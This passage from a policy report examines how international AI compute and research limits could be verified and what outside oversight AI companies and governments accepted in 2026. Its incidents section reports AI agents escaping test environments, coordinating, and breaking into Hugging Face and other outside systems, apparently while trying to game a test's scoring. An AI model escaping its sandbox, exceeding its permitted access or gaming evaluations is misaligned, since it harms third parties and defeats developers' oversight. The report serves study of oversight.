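| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Yes |

The most dangerous cases are in the middle of the table. A group of 100 to 1,000 chips might escape notice and could reach the ban threshold within months or even weeks. The treaty's 16-chip limit forbids such a group but does not help inspectors find it.

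### Better algorithms and scattered chips

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, the safe number of unmonitored chips will fall just as fast, from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. A rule based on this reasoning would then have to cover single chips, and eventually home computers.

Someone with 16 hidden chips could also finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. If they waited about a year and a half and then trained for eleven months, they would have a model as good as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model after roughly two and a half years, rather than the five years it would take if they started at once. This assumes that research continues somewhere and that they learn the results.

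Progress isn't steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. That was nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could make a limit obsolete before governments could agree on a new one.

Spreading training over several sites also weakens the limit. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips, which would cost about $50 million. If the chips worked together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. Slow connections between sites would make them much slower, but even at a tenth of the speed they would need only six months.

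The draft treaty covers training spread across several sites by treating chips that work together as one group, wherever they are. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored group, which makes such training harder. So the arrangement would clearly be illegal, but inspectors at any one site would see nothing unusual. They would be more likely to notice the purchase of 1,600 chips, or to hear about it from someone involved.

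### Restrictions on research

Research needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so chips are a weaker clue to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), by Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, cites a study of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would do that much work in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

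However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group may therefore need a large data centre to test its idea. Inspectors can find most large data centres, and could review the code for each training run for unfamiliar methods. Code review is probably the most promising of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue, because it wouldn't require inspectors to find the secret group first. But it can't catch a group that also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

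Other measures focus on the fairly small number of people with the necessary skills. Whistleblowers could receive rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Declared developers might have to admit permanent auditors, as American nuclear power stations have done since 1978.

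Scher expects a legal ban alone to discourage most people. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. The figure also doesn't show who would continue. A government that thinks it needs the research for its security could protect its scientists from prosecution and give them chips.

At companies that declare themselves, Scher favours having an AI system read the code and report only suspected violations. Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms. If a company's engineers made 20,000 changes to its code each week and the system wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, inspectors would have to check 100 innocent changes every week. They would also need to know that the company had shown the system all its code.

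AI systems that do research would make the staff-based methods less useful. A secret project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer staff to interview. Inspectors might then have to rely on chips alone, even though chips are a poor clue to research. One advantage, according to Scher, is that intensive monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of scientists.

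Scher is unsure how well governments could check compliance with a research ban, and warns that they could misuse some of these measures for surveillance or political repression. That risk is greater with a research ban than with a compute limit, because inspectors must examine what people write and discuss instead of machines.

### Protecting trade secrets and model weights

An AI company's most valuable secret is often its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that obtained them could run the model without paying to train it. Inspectors have to check the weights and code, so AI inspections need an equivalent of managed access, which protects secrets at chemical plants.

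Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could test a developer's model on a computer in a guarded room. The inspectors would supply the machine and make sure nobody had tampered with it. The developer would load the model, guard the exits and control what information left the room. The inspectors could take away only the result of their tests, which might be a pass or fail. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing that does a similar job by running an agreed program on data that neither side can read. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

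Limiting how much information leaves the room protects weights well because they are large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. If only one megabyte a day could leave the room, copying the model would take more than 2,700 years. But the idea behind a better training method may fit into a few sentences, and an inspector who has read the code can remember it. Automated review that returns only a very short answer therefore protects ideas better, though it gives inspectors less chance to follow up on something odd.

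The monitoring equipment is also a risk, because a network tap could be secretly built to spy or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, and that each take apart a random sample of the devices to check them. A switch that lets inspectors turn off chips remotely would be even more sensitive, since a rival could use it to shut down a country's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown.

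Inspection would also show other governments where the most important data centres are. Baker and colleagues think this risk is manageable, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. But each of them could retaliate if the other attacked. A weaker country might fear that its data centres would be attacked as Iran's enrichment plants were, especially since Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips concentrated in a few known places are easier to disable.

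Military and intelligence agencies have the most to hide, and the draft treaty allows lighter inspection of their data centres, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Without an exception like this, the United States and China would be unlikely to sign. But the devices meant to replace human inspectors at these sites are not ready, and a government that wanted to break the treaty would probably do so there.

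## How much outside oversight have the AI powers and companies accepted?

By the start of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had agreed to let a foreign body inspect its developers. Some American companies had gone further than their government. Anthropic had given outside evaluators wide access to its systems, and OpenAI had promised the same but had so far delivered less. Only the European Union could demand to examine a frontier model and penalise a company that refused.

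| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who may look | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments, by political promise | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| White House accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company picks | Bad publicity |
| Early access for the UK's AI Security Institute | Nobody | The institute, if the company and Washington agree | The company can release the model anyway |
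| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, by agreements with four organisations | Their staff, within limits that OpenAI sets | The assessors may say so in public |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic, by agreement | Six people from one organisation, and others with less access | The evaluators may say so, if their terms let them publish |
| EU AI Act | Companies that put models on the EU market | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Fines, and possibly loss of the market |

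### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, escaped the test environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR's investigators thought the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

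Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed and entered the systems of three outside organisations. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has yet tested that figure.

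International oversight of AI agents that can break into computers would come after the first harm. Oversight of AI would still be preventive for the much larger harms people fear, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack that shuts down a power grid. Like the Indian nuclear test of 1974, the break-ins showed governments a gap in their rules.

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its public release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it sells its evaluation skills and wanted to work inside AI companies, but the dates support it.

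### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up the incident channel and a regular AI Dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The United States and the Soviet Union were clearer about what counted as an incident in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

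Even a vaguely defined channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a call from Washington might help. But the caller could be lying, and the channel gives Beijing no right to examine the agents' records.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent first applied the new promise to "any military decisions" but then to "major military actions",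 which would leave out a great deal. An officer who approved a machine's targets too quickly to check them might satisfy either version.

Chinese accounts were more general. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese summary included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

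The American government refuses more outside oversight on grounds of sovereignty and competition. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". On competition, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

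In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China supported discussing an international body within the United Nations. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it means controls such as the American limits on chip exports. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States extended those limits to advanced chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. China risks little by supporting a UN body while the United States is certain to refuse one, so its support is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors.

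Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Reporting incidents

Some developers are already legally required to report incidents to national or regional authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposes files may not qualify. October's open letter from scientists called for a register partly because no international body receives these reports.

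A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. Reports from victims are therefore a useful check on reports from developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the single page asks each company for four layers of control:

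1. technical controls that watch what its models can do and keep them from entering other systems unintentionally;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor to run an easy test. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to work on common standards, which governments might later put into law.

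### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had made a more specific promise earlier in September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would embed outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

The first partner Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. Their objection is reasonable, because a consultant that hopes to sell a company's products has a motive to avoid embarrassing it.

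The arrangement with METR looks more independent and is already in place. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks and incidents. It can remove narrowly defined secrets from a report, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed text.

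Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and at the lowest an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at that level with a review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

These terms followed hard bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. The companies had a real problem, since an evaluator could reveal a training method to a competitor. But a detail of how a company trains its models may be both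 a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger.

### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

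The published terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About that of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep back | Customer data, legal documents, model design | Material it withholds for security, trade secrecy or technical reasons | Anything it declines to approve |
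| Limits on publishing | Narrow removals, which METR can dispute | Removals of confidential material; staff remarks need confirmation | Removals; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's managers will see findings that the public does not. The ban on publishing results about internal models is still a serious restriction, because the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's internal testing.

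In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation, which could deter the employees most worth hearing from speaking. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

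Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September pledge an "overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also reports that after the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they trusted less than their own. That is at most 18 person-days, about a third of the time the IAEA may spend on routine inspections of one ordinary reactor in a year.

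Mowshowitz (2026) gives a fairer verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he finds that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks the terms may well satisfy the White House accord, but if so, that is mostly because the accord requires little.

If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce will publish what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. But Transluce can't report the refusal to an outside authority like the IAEA's Board, so readers will have to decide for themselves what the refusal means.

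### Early access for Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests models before release if their developers agree. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way, but Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

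Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official explained, "They're American companies." LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the Mythos decision to the same request, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

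The US government reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan says he is very confident that the institute will test the latest models, but warns that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any deal will last.

The institute had no right to access the models, and the companies and the US government broke no rules by withholding them. Money was not the obstacle, since the institute is the best-funded government body of its kind. Other governments that want to test American models before release also have no right to access them.

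### The European Union's powers

The EU has turned access to its market into a power to inspect. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can act in stages:

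1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is itself a ground for a fine.

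The European Commission can investigate an AI developer that has harmed no one, and the developer's home government has no veto. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion. Withdrawing its models from the EU could cost it up to €10 billion a year, so the threat of losing that market is much stronger than the fine. That threat is weaker against a company that sells little in Europe, and a company can also choose to stay out. In 2024 Meta said it would keep a new model out of the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. Other governments can also make enforcement costly. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

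The Act does not cover military uses or most testing before release, and the July agents were still at that testing stage. The Commission, which can impose penalties, may have no right to examine such work until later. METR's staff at Anthropic can see it while it is happening but cannot penalise anyone.

### Appeals from other leaders

Leaders without a frontier AI developer of their own have pressed for more outside oversight. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre made a joint appeal. Another call followed in Paris on 9 November, though reports differ on how many people signed it. In a speech in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight.

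None of these appeals is binding. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses research and cannot inspect developers. Finland and Norway have more influence through trade than through the UN. Finland helps make EU law, and Norway usually adopts the EU's market rules.

As of early December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit of leading economies in Miami in the middle of the month. Trump and Xi expect to meet there, and they also have decisions to make on tariffs and their trade truce. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the United States, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make a single set of global AI standards the presidency's main focus. The G20's declarations are not binding, and because it works by consensus, the United States can keep stronger commitments out of them.

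### Did the incidents move anyone?

The companies moved further toward accepting outside oversight than the AI powers did. Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed other researchers, and within four months of the attack both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with outside evaluators. The attack was probably not the only cause. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, and Altman was responding to a rival's promise. Both companies may also soon sell shares to the public, which gives them another reason to look careful.

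An effect on governments is harder to see. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel two months after the attack, and both have an obvious use for one when agents stray into foreign computers. But the White House blocked British testing in the same month, and Trump continued to reject international rules. No government agreed to let anyone else penalise it or its developers.

The European Commission's authority to inspect took effect three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but it was not a response to the incidents. EU legislators had already set the date for enforcement when they adopted the AI Act in 2024.
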